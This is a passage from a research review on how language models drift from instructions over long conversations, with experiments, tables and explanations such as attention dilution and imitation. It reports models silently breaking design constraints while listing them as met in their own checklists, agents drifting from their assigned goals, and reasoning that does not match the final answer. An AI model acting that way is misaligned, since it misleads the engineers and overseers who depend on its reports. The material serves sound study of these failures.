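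The rate depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, it ranged from 7.9% to 93.4%, and with GPT-5.4, from 42.1% to 98.7%. The last column below gives the average share of a brief's constraints that Opus judged the proposals to have stretched or broken.

| Model | Knows-but-violates, Opus judge | Knows-but-violates, GPT-5.4 judge | Constraints not fully met, Opus judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
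| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 15.2% |

The knows-but-violates rate doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because a first draft can also miss constraints. With GPT-5.4 as judge, proposals from a single message averaged 3.24 out of 4, and the average fell to 2.90 under pressure. Opus gave higher scores, so the judges differ on how often models miss constraints, but its average fell by about the same amount, from 3.77 to 3.45.

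The Opus judge rated most of these cases as mild, giving 91.1% of the knows-but-violates cases a score of 3, which means that a constraint was stretched. In a pump design, a reported mass of 12 kg that excludes the mounting bracket might count as stretching the mass limit, while 13 kg would break it.

Among the 109 runs that people checked, the share with at least one outright violation rose from 7.7% for single messages to 36.6% under pressure. Of the 486 individual constraints that both people and a model judge labelled, people marked 27 as violated and the judge marked none. An engineer who relies on a model judge to check a revised design could therefore miss serious errors.

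The requests also made the proposals more complicated. Proposals under pressure contained an average of 14.6 methodological elements, such as components and stages, compared with 9.7 in proposals from a single message. Extra parts use up budgets, and models did worst on resource limits, failing to meet 19.8% of them but only 2.5% of prohibitions. In the pump brief, a model would be more likely to break the limits on mass and cost than a ban on a particular material.

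Kruthof accepts that models may add components partly because they are following the user's latest request, which arguably should take priority. But they also had standing instructions to keep to the brief, and a helpful reply would at least point out the conflict. In five commercial models, Kruthof found 282 cases of a stretched or broken constraint, and the model openly proposed changing the constraint in only two of them. In 229 cases, the model included the constraint in its own final checklist but never flagged the problem.

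### Do checkpoints help?

Checkpoints had mixed results. With them, Qwen3-235B had a knows-but-violates rate of 36.0%, down from 55.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of 86.8%, down from 98.7%. The rate barely changed for Llama 3.3 70B (93.4% to 92.1%) or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (76.3% to 72.4%), and stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet's improvement may have been larger than this, because an output limit cut off many of its answers. Among its complete final answers, the rate fell from 26 out of 26 to 11 out of 20.

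Checkpoints don't always work, probably because the models could already restate the constraints. A model can restate them correctly even when its current design doesn't meet them.

In a small test by Kruthof with ten software briefs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a knows-but-violates rate of 80.0%, close to its rate on research proposals. But it also missed a constraint in 19 of 20 single-message runs, so pressure wasn't the cause. The test is too small to show whether repeated requests have the same effect on code.

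### Does drift keep growing?

Drift doesn't necessarily grow with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that it levelled off in conversations of about eight to ten turns. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens with those that GPT-4.1 gave in the same conversation. Their measure for turn t is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

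D(t) = KL(tested model's probabilities ‖ GPT-4.1's probabilities)

In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In another, it played a customer in simulated conversations with a shop or an airline. The divergence between the two models, which is zero when they agree exactly, went up and down without rising steadily.

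To find the level at which drift settles, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

If b is negative, high values of D tend to fall and low values tend to rise, and the expected change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so this point is about 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. The evidence doesn't establish this, because random values scattered around a fixed average would also give a slope of about −1. The results do support the simpler claim that divergence had no clear upward trend.

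Reminders of the goal generally helped. In the customer conversations, they lowered divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge's average scores from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. In the rewriting task, the estimated level of divergence fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

A model can also stop meeting its brief early in a conversation and then level off. When Kruthof scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turn by turn, the share of proposals that stretched or broke a constraint rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, after the first request for improvement, and then more slowly to 86.8% at the fifth. GPT-5.4's share never exceeded 21.1%.

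Some models can retain facts for much longer. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts and rules, such as a project's code name, followed by up to 200 turns in which each user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, sometimes including false versions of the facts. A DeepSeek model still had all 12 right after 200 turns, and GPT-4o had made no mistakes when the researchers stopped its test after 142.

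This is good evidence that models don't inevitably forget the start of a long conversation. But as Ma and Liu acknowledge, the test mostly required finding and repeating stated facts, and the whole conversation fitted in the context. The models also summarised the conversation as they went, which put fresh copies of the facts near the end. GPT-4o could repeat facts over a long conversation, but in another test in the same paper it failed to follow instructions it had just received. It listed five items when asked for at least eight, and wrote 326 words when asked for 1,000.

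Longer tests of instructions show a steadier decline. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,400 conversations of 50 turns with 11 models, using constraints from real conversations, such as avoiding pronouns. Between the first and last turns, the share of replies that met every current constraint fell by an average of 26% with one constraint, 38% with three from the start, and 63% when the user added constraints one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the share fell by up to 12%, 25% and 40% respectively.

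The 63% figure overstates the effect of conversation length, because it compares a first turn that had one constraint with a last turn that had three. Adding constraints gradually still seems to make the task harder, since models did worse after receiving the third constraint than when they received all three at the start. For models with a small context window, the researchers dropped the oldest messages when a conversation became too long, so some failures may have come from constraints that the model could no longer read.

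Replacing a constraint with a new one brought accuracy back to about its starting level, but accuracy then often fell faster than before. So models can follow a recent instruction well even late in a long conversation.

People also change their minds during real projects. In one example from *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a user sets a product's price at 99, raises all prices by 50, and later returns to 99. The model must use the final price and recalculate everything that depends on it. The benchmark has 209 tasks in Chinese, with conversations of 12 to 76 turns. GPT-5.5, the best of 22 model configurations, met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses. The researchers chose difficult tasks from a larger set, and each task has about 30 scored items on average, so the failure rate isn't typical. But the result does show that a recent leading model can still use an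 outdated value or miss an early detail.

### General reminders and specific corrections

A reminder may work better if it identifies what has gone wrong. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Over time, the models showed the assigned symptoms less consistently. A short reminder to stay in character reduced this drift by 22% to 27%, repeating the full description reduced it by 35% to 38%, and instructions that named the behaviours to correct reduced it by 87%. Waiting until drift appeared before giving a reminder worked no better than giving reminders on a fixed schedule.

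The 87% figure may be too optimistic for other uses. The model that wrote the corrections was given scores from the same questionnaire that the researchers used to measure success, and playing a character is a much less strict requirement than a limit on mass. Kruthof tested something closer to engineering work. After each turn, GPT-5.4-mini named the constraints that the proposal had missed. The knows-but-violates rate fell by 26 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but there was no clear change for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-235B. There were few runs, and the monitor could have overlooked violations.

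For a pump, a program can give a more dependable correction by adding up the weights of the parts and reporting that the design now weighs 12.8 kg, over its 12 kg limit. Neither experiment tested such feedback, so the engineer would still need to repeat the check after the model's next revision.

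## Why does a model drift from its instructions?

Researchers have two main explanations for drift. An instruction may lose influence as more text follows it, or a model may imitate its own earlier replies, including any that broke the instruction. Experiments support both explanations, but most used small models, older models or artificial conversations, so they don't show how much each effect contributes to drift when an engineer works with a leading model today.

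### How an instruction could lose influence

A language model combines information from earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Before the model produces a token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a head spread its weight evenly, an instruction of P tokens followed by t other tokens would receive

share of attention = P / (P + t).

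A pump brief of 100 tokens would get half of the weight after 100 more tokens, 10% after 900, and 1% after 9,900. The brief stays in the context, but according to the attention-decay hypothesis, its effect on the output shrinks with its weight, and the model increasingly writes whatever the recent text and its training make likely.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less as a conversation went on. The researchers ran 200 conversations in which two copies of the chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test a copy at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a fixed question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored the answer from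 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French.

Li, Liu and colleagues measured the share of one attention head's weight that went to the system prompt in 12 conversations with a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B. The share fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level within each reply. If attention were spread evenly over all the text, the share would fall steadily with every token, whoever wrote it, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that a model's own tokens stay close to the earlier text in its internal representation, while the other speaker's tokens add something new that draws attention away. They prove a version of this for a simplified model, but concede that their measurements show only that drift and falling attention occur together.

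The chatbot also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it could read only the partner's messages. Weaker attention to its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French", might explain why a chatbot returns to English, but not why it adopts a cheerful tone that only its partner was told to use. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found a similar effect in 20-turn debates between different models, though some adopted their partner's style much more readily than others. Conversations between two chatbots may therefore show more drift than an engineer would see.

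### Restoring the lost attention

If falling attention to the system prompt causes drift, raising that attention should reduce it. Li, Liu and colleagues tried this with a method called split-softmax. When an attention head gives the system prompt a share π of its attention weight, the method raises the share to π^k, with k between 0 and 1, and reduces the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

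LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its system prompt better, but scored lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the two methods lowered the MMLU score by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repeating the system prompt worked better later. This doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Attention to the system prompt should have fallen furthest late in the conversation, and split-softmax boosts small shares of attention by the largest proportion, so it should have helped most then.

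Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, tested dilution more directly. The experiment gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Since the later text was identical, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. The difference D shrank roughly as a power of the number of later tokens:

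D(t) ∝ t^(−α)

In the deeper layers of trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7. When α is 0.6, the difference falls to a quarter when the text becomes ten times longer.

Xiang then cancelled the dilution by adding a boost to the prompt's attention that grew with the length of the text. In a late layer of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equally strong boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53. So dilution does make the prompt's internal trace fade, at least in this very small model. The full boost also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%. A half-strength boost raised it by 2.6%.

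A model can lose some trace of its prompt and still follow the instruction, so a test on a real instruction matters more. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to write 2,048 tokens and answer only in French. The half-strength attention boost raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, boosts raised the share from 84% to 94–100%, but a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text. The growing boost had no advantage in eight-turn conversations either. Extra attention to an instruction evidently helps whether or not attention has faded, so the success of a boost doesn't prove that fading caused the failures.

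Attention weights are also a poor measure of how much a model uses a passage. Xiang found that trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and on some punctuation, even though these carry little information about the prompt. This makes the measurements from a single head in LLaMA2-7B harder to interpret.

### What fading attention doesn't explain

The models in Kruthof's test could restate the constraints that their proposals broke, so they still had access to the brief. Laban and Hayashi found large losses when they split an instruction into just two messages, which gives other text little chance to dilute it.

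A supporter of the hypothesis could answer that asking a model to restate the brief directs its attention there, while asking it to add a component doesn't. Leins and colleagues describe a related proposal by other researchers, that attention cannot increase its focus on the task as competing text builds up. On this view, a model could recall the 12 kg limit perfectly when asked and still give it too little weight when choosing a motor.

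Some instructions also last longer than we would expect from dilution. Xiang let small models write freely and trained a classifier to guess the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail or a change of genre, but it could still identify the prompt's language with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Once the model has begun in French, each new token continues a French text, so the output stays in French even as the prompt's direct influence fades, and a mistake could persist in the same way.

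### Imitating replies that broke the instruction

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses scripted conversations to test whether models imitate earlier replies. In one, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then insert between 1 and 50 questions, each with "EU" already filled in as the model's reply. Finally, they ask a new question and see whether the model answers "USA", as instructed, or "EU", following the pattern.

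Other conversations required full replies. For example, the instruction might be to translate into Russian while the scripted replies were in French, or to write JavaScript while they were in Python. The table shows how often seven of the 13 models followed the instruction, averaged over all script lengths, and the shortest script at which a model followed it half the time or less.

| Model (2026 test) | Fixed answers: followed | Fixed answers: half or less at | Full replies: followed | Full replies: half or less at |
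| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 replies |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 replies | 67% | 22 replies |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 replies | 62% | 16 replies |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 reply | 57% | 43 replies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 reply | 19% | 2 replies |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 reply | 4% | 1 reply |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 reply | 32% | 6 replies |

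The averages for fixed answers range from 1% to 99%. Camassa and Shiller found no significant relation between these averages and scores on IFBench or on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. They don't know why the Llama models did so well. With full replies, models that scored higher on IFBench tended to resist the pattern better, though the relation fell just short of statistical significance.

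Full replies may be safer because they vary. In a follow-up, the researchers had three models label each question with one word, "science" or "humanities". The models had to read the question to choose a label, but they imitated the script about as readily as they had with "USA" and "EU". When the replies were a few sentences of free text unrelated to the question, the models resisted imitation at least as well as in the translation and coding tasks. In engineering work, a compliance table with "meets requirement" in 40 consecutive rows may therefore carry more risk than 40 paragraphs of design discussion, although the study did not test such a table.

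How often models followed an instruction also depended on its content. They followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, but one to say "I hate being helpful" only 18% of the time. On the fixed answers that tested values and facts, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 87% when the instruction agreed with its training and 6% when it didn't. Models may therefore drift more from a brief that asks for something unusual than from one that asks for common practice.

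Letting a model reason before answering helped a great deal. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% (10% in the paper's main results) to 64% on fixed answers and from 57% to 92% on full replies. Hermes-4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed answers and from 4% to 60% on full replies. But Hermes-4 sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the scripted one. Correct reasoning therefore does not guarantee a correct result, so an engineer still has to check the design itself.

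Asking the model what it will do cannot replace that check. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time and then did so 93% of the time. Making a prediction also changed behaviour, raising GPT-5.2's score by 23 percentage points and lowering Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 27.

These conversations are artificial. A real user would probably object long before the fiftieth wrong answer, and a model might reasonably treat the scripted user's silence as acceptance. The experiment also starts with replies that already break the instruction, so it can explain how one lapse leads to more, but not why the first one happens.

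### Replacing a model's real replies

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Laban and Hayashi's sharded tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They then replaced all but the last of each model's own replies with "Acknowledged.", kept the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again.

Removing the replies raised the average score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577. This recovered a small part of the loss from sharding, since scores had been 0.14 to 0.22 higher, depending on the model, when the whole instruction was in one message. But the average combines large gains and large losses. Scores for calls to software tools rose by 0.223, while scores for code fell by 0.133, perhaps because the deleted replies contained useful code. On tasks scored as pass or fail, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329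 successes became failures.

Deleting replies also shortens the conversation, which could help by reducing dilution. To test this, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged." until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the average score by 0.069 and the long ones by 0.068. The content of the old replies evidently mattered more than their length. But repeated filler may be easier to ignore than real text, so the test doesn't rule out dilution.

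The researchers then took 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than with the full instruction, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model regenerate everything after it. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Most replacements had no effect, and about one in nine made the result worse. The effect of a replacement depended little on how close the reply was to the end of the conversation.

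The 63.7% partly reflects luck, because each conversation had several chances to improve and models can respond differently to the same input even at temperature 0. To account for this, the researchers regenerated 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B both with and without an edit. Editing one reply still raised the average score, but by 0.085, compared with 0.148 in the main experiment. So a model's own replies do cause some later failures, but deleting all of them would also remove useful work. In three kinds of task where the researchers measured attention inside Qwen3-14B, how much attention a reply received didn't predict whether replacing it would help.

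*Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) uses the term "attention pollution" for interference from earlier errors and distracting text, and "attention dilution" for useful information being surrounded by a growing amount of irrelevant history. A longer context window might give a model room for more text, but it wouldn't remove a wrong assumption made early in the conversation.

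### Agents that have to change course

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in simulated share trading. The system prompt gave an agent a lasting goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but told it to pursue profit first. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to return to the lasting goal. An engineer creates a similar situation by asking a model for the cheapest possible prototype and then returning to the pump's 12 kg limit.

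The score for drift through action compares two runs. If an agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission shares when that was its goal from the start, but only 60% after a period of seeking profit, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, which here means the agent's failure to sell high-emission shares it had already bought.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted more the longer they had sought profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading periods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, but it scored 0.72 for inaction after 64 periods, when emails and news articles also pushed it towards profit. Inaction scores were generally higher than action scores, which suggests that an agent may find it easier to make new choices correctly than to undo old ones. In a pump design, for example, an agent might choose light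 new parts but keep the heavy motor from the cheap prototype.

Arike and colleagues then changed the agents' history to look for the cause:

- To test distance, they replaced the profit-seeking period with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower, with one exception, Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score.
- To test imitation, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with a nonsense sentence. The more of these an agent had in its context, the worse it did afterwards.
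- To test whether better reasoning in the history helps, they had GPT-4o mini continue Claude 3.5 Sonnet's conversations and the reverse. GPT-4o mini drifted less than usual and Sonnet drifted more, but most of the differences weren't statistically significant.
- To test whether large portfolios were simply harder to manage, they kept the portfolio and deleted the conversation. Longer profit-seeking periods then no longer led to more drift.

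These results support imitation more than distance as an explanation for drift. The researchers call the nonsense test only suggestive, because most of the correlations between its results and each model's original drift weren't significant. Copying nonsense is also different from continuing to buy profitable shares.

Imitating its own earlier behaviour can also help an agent follow its instructions. When outside messages pushed an agent towards another goal but its earlier actions had followed its instructions, a firmly worded system prompt kept drift low. Arike and colleagues think the agents stayed on course partly by repeating their earlier choices. While designing the messages, the researchers also noticed that arguments about being helpful, for example to pension funds, swayed agents more than blunt demands did. Leins and colleagues likewise suggest that training models to please users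 may add to drift.

### Does a model drift gradually or suddenly?

Most published curves slope downwards smoothly, but they are averages over many conversations. Suppose that in each of ten conversations a model follows a rule perfectly and then abandons it completely, after turn 1 in the first conversation, after turn 2 in the second, and so on. Average compliance falls by ten percentage points a turn, even though it drops all at once in each conversation.

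A small exploratory study looked individually at 26 conversations with Llama 3.1 70B, 14 of which had an instruction never to use contractions such as "don't". The model broke its instructions in 21 of the 26 conversations, and in 20 of these the change was abrupt, most often around turn 10. Imitation could explain this, since the first contraction puts an example in the context for the model to copy.

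The evidence is weak. The study used one model, recorded its internal state only every five turns, and changed nothing to test what causes drift. All 12 dialogues about safety instructions ended in failure because their prompts were so aggressive. A ban on contractions also makes drift more likely to look sudden, because a reply either contains a contraction or doesn't. In the experiments by Camassa and Shiller, models switched to the scripted pattern sharply when the answers were fixed and more gradually when they wrote full replies. Drift may be sudden or gradual, depending on the instruction.

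### Steering the model at every token

An instruction that acts on every token can't lose influence just because it is far back in the conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a small add-on network that reads an instruction separately and adjusts the model's internal state as it writes each token. The researchers compared this method with ordinary prompting in ten-turn conversations with Gemma-2-9B. In each conversation, the replies had to express a concept, such as characters from superhero stories. With prompting, the concept appeared only in the first user message. Model judges scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept.

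| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt in the first message only | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

By turn 10, prompting did little better than giving no instruction, which scored 0.16. Repeating the prompt in every user message kept the score at 1.27, and combining repeated prompts with steering kept it at 1.62.

Imitation doesn't easily explain the sharp fall at turn 2, because the only earlier reply the model could imitate was a good example of the concept. It's more plausible that the prompt lost influence, although the model may also have taken it to apply only to the first request. Steering also weakened over the ten turns, so constant access to the instruction wasn't enough to prevent drift.

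Training made a larger difference. The original add-on was trained only on single replies. A version trained with one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of its requests scored at least 1.33 overall at turn 10, compared with 0.75 for the original. The overall score also covers fluency and answering the user's question. Some drift may therefore occur because models train mostly on short exchanges, as Li, Liu and colleagues also propose. Chen and colleagues improved small models by training them on sharded conversations, which supports this explanation too.

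### Which explanations rest on intervention?

Imitation is the explanation with the most direct support, because researchers changed the earlier replies and the later ones changed as a result. The effect appeared with scripted replies, replies that models had written themselves, and the trading agents' history. None of these experiments measured how often imitation causes drift in ordinary projects.

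Interventions also support two parts of the case for lost influence. Dilution weakens a prompt's internal trace in a very small model, and strengthening an instruction makes several models follow it better. But the evidence that natural fading causes a model to break its instructions is still mainly correlational. Interventions also provide evidence that short training conversations contribute to drift, but only in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

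The sudden break around turn 10 and the greater effect of appeals to helpfulness are only observations. The evidence for Laban and Hayashi's four causes is correlational.

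## How often does a model contradict itself about facts?

The measured rate depends heavily on how researchers look for contradictions. The most quoted figure, 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, dates from 2023. Researchers had the model write the same sentence twice and looked for contradictions between the two versions, but a reader of the original text would have seen only one of them. Counts of contradictions within a single long text range from about 0.1 to more than 10 per 10,000 words, and differences between the checkers probably explain much of that range.

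### Writing the same sentence twice

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, developed a way to trigger contradictions, detect them and revise the text. In one example, ChatGPT described William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher at MIT, and wrote: "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." The method then took three steps:

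1. To trigger a contradiction, a small program reduced the sentence to a subject and a relation with a gap after them: "He; was born; _". ChatGPT received the text that came before the sentence, but not the sentence itself, and had to write a new one that filled the gap. It wrote "He was born in 1960."
2. To detect the contradiction, ChatGPT read both sentences, explained whether they conflicted, and then answered yes or no.
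3. To revise the text, ChatGPT removed the conflicting information and kept the rest, which left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

Both dates were wrong, since Wikipedia gives Freeman's birth year as 1957, so deleting the date was safer than choosing one. The researchers ran the process three times on each text and then deleted any sentence that the detector still flagged.

Four models each wrote three descriptions of 30 subjects, including Homer Simpson and a season of Austrian ice hockey. The 360 texts averaged 7 to 13 sentences, depending on the model. Two people labelled each pair of sentences. The table shows the share of sentences for which the method triggered at least one contradiction, followed by the results when ChatGPT detected contradictions and revised the text.

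| Model that wrote the text (2023) | Sentences contradicted | Detection F1 | Contradictions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 79.9 | 76.3% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 83.7 | 89.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 80.2 | 85.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 78.6 | 82.7% |

The revised texts had at least 95% as many uncontradicted sentences as the originals. Detection depended heavily on the detector used, and Vicuna 13B found only 25% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's texts, often because it invented reasons why two statements were compatible.

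Deleting contradictory statements works better for an encyclopedia entry than for a design. If a draft pump design gives supply voltages of both 24 V and 48 V, deleting both removes the contradiction but leaves the electrician without a specified voltage.

### What the 17.7% counts

ChatGPT's description of Freeman contained the 1955 date and nothing that conflicted with it. ChatGPT gave the 1960 date only when the researchers asked for another sentence. The 17.7% therefore measures how unstable the model's statements were, not how often one sentence in a text contradicted another. Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only sentences written for the same position in a text, and they leave contradictions between different positions to future work.

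The contradiction rate also depends on how the researchers ask for the second sentence. When ChatGPT just continued the text, the new sentence was often about something else, so the rate was 5.1%. The rate was 10.3% when ChatGPT answered questions about the original sentence and 0.2% when it rephrased that sentence. The researchers chose the method with the highest rate because they wanted to expose as many errors as possible.

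Lowering the temperature for the original text made little difference. The detector flagged 17.4% of sentences at temperature 0 and 18.3% at temperature 1. On another 100 subjects, it flagged 12.7% of sentences, with a higher rate for obscure subjects than for popular ones. If the same holds for components, a model will contradict itself more often about a rare valve than about a common one.

Giving the models documents to consult reduced contradictions but didn't eliminate them. On short factual questions, the detector flagged contradictions in 18.2% of ChatGPT's answers without documents and 12.7% with them. For Llama 2 70B, the rate fell from 38.0% to 21.5%. The remaining contradictions often arose when the documents were irrelevant or didn't contain the answer.

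### Contradictions within one text

Most research on visible contradictions uses fiction, because a long story contains many names, dates and places that have to stay the same. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then used o4-mini to look for 19 types of inconsistency, such as a changed name or an impossible date, and to quote the conflicting passages.

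| Model (results published March 2026) | Average words per story | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3,724 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 | 0.09 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 averaged the same number of errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the only two models examined for this, a story's errors rose roughly in proportion to its length.

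Contradictory statements were often far apart. For conflicting dates, the average distance was 30% of the story, or about 2,700 words in a text of 9,000. A reviewer who checks a design document one page at a time would probably miss many such conflicts.

In two Qwen3 models, passages with errors had 12% to 19% higher entropy on average than the text as a whole, meaning that the model spread its probability over more possible next tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues suggest running a check wherever entropy is high. But an engineer can't tell from a difference between averages how many contradictions such checks would catch.

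The counts in the table are probably too low, because the researchers' checker found only 55% of the 1,000 errors they planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found 17%, but they earned $1 per story and finished all 200 in two days, so they can't have read closely. A careful reviewer might do much better.

### Why a newer test found far more

Wan and Chen (2026) adapted the same benchmark for newer models in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. When the models wrote a story of about 10,000 words in one go, the judge flagged 8.0 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5.6 Luna and 9.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. According to Wan and Chen, the original benchmark's code counts each type of error at most once per story. Counted that way, the rates were 5.4 and 6.2, still around 50 times the earlier figure for GPT-5.

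It's very unlikely that newer models contradict themselves 50 times as often. Wan and Chen used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and changed its instructions. In a trial on 20 stories, explicitly marking every chapter as text to check nearly tripled the number of reports, and about the same share were correct as without the marking. Of the problems that people confirmed, the judge found about 91% with the marking and 38% without it.

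The new judge also reported errors that weren't there. Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of consistent statements into stories, and the judge reported six of them as contradictions of the kind being tested. It reported some kind of error in 79% of the pairs, mostly a change of style that the insertion had caused. It also assigned each planted contradiction to about four types on average.

Many of the reports have little to do with facts, such as those about abandoned plot lines. A contradiction in fiction can also be deliberate, as when a character lies. Conflicts between quantities are the type closest to the pump's two voltages, and the judge flagged about 1.6 of them per 10,000 words for both models. If that rate carried over, a long design document might contain one or two, but neither study tested technical documents.

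### How a birth date changes over 100,000 words

For longer stories, Wan and Chen had the models write one chapter at a time, with a shared outline and one of two kinds of memory. The first was a summary of the whole story, which the model rewrote after every chapter. The second was a structured record, in which the model kept separate entries for each character, past event and unresolved plot point. With the structured record, the model could also search or reread earlier chapters.

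The judge checked only the last 10,000 words or so of each story against everything before them, because it couldn't list every error in a very long text. In an earlier trial where it checked whole stories, it flagged only 2.5 times as many errors in stories that were five times as long. The table shows errors flagged per 10,000 words checked.

| Model and memory (2026) | 10,000-word story | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
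| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, running summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |

In one 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates are central to the plot. One character, Dr. Vale, gives her birth year as 1961. The model's running summary later puts it at "approximately 1963", and a chapter near the end gives 6 February 1963. The summary was more than 4,000 words long by then, so it had room for the exact year. The model evidently changed the date while rewriting the summary and then used the new date in the story.

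With the structured record, the model kept Dr. Vale's birth year consistent after first stating it. But a record can just as easily preserve a wrong value. In a shorter horror story, the model with the structured record renamed Bishop Armitage to Bishop Haldane partway through. The judge flagged 15 errors in that story and 6 in the version written from summaries.

### Reasoning that doesn't match the answer

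Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer sometimes doesn't follow from it. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to compare models' reasoning with their answers in transcripts from AI safety tests. The mismatch rate ranged from 0% to 26%, depending on the model and the task.

On open-ended moral questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each had a contradiction rate of about 1%, while gpt-oss-120b had 10%. On multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training, Gemini had the highest rate at 26%, followed by DeepSeek at 15% and gpt-oss-120b at 7%. Santano suggests that some models cut their reasoning short when the answer is only a letter.

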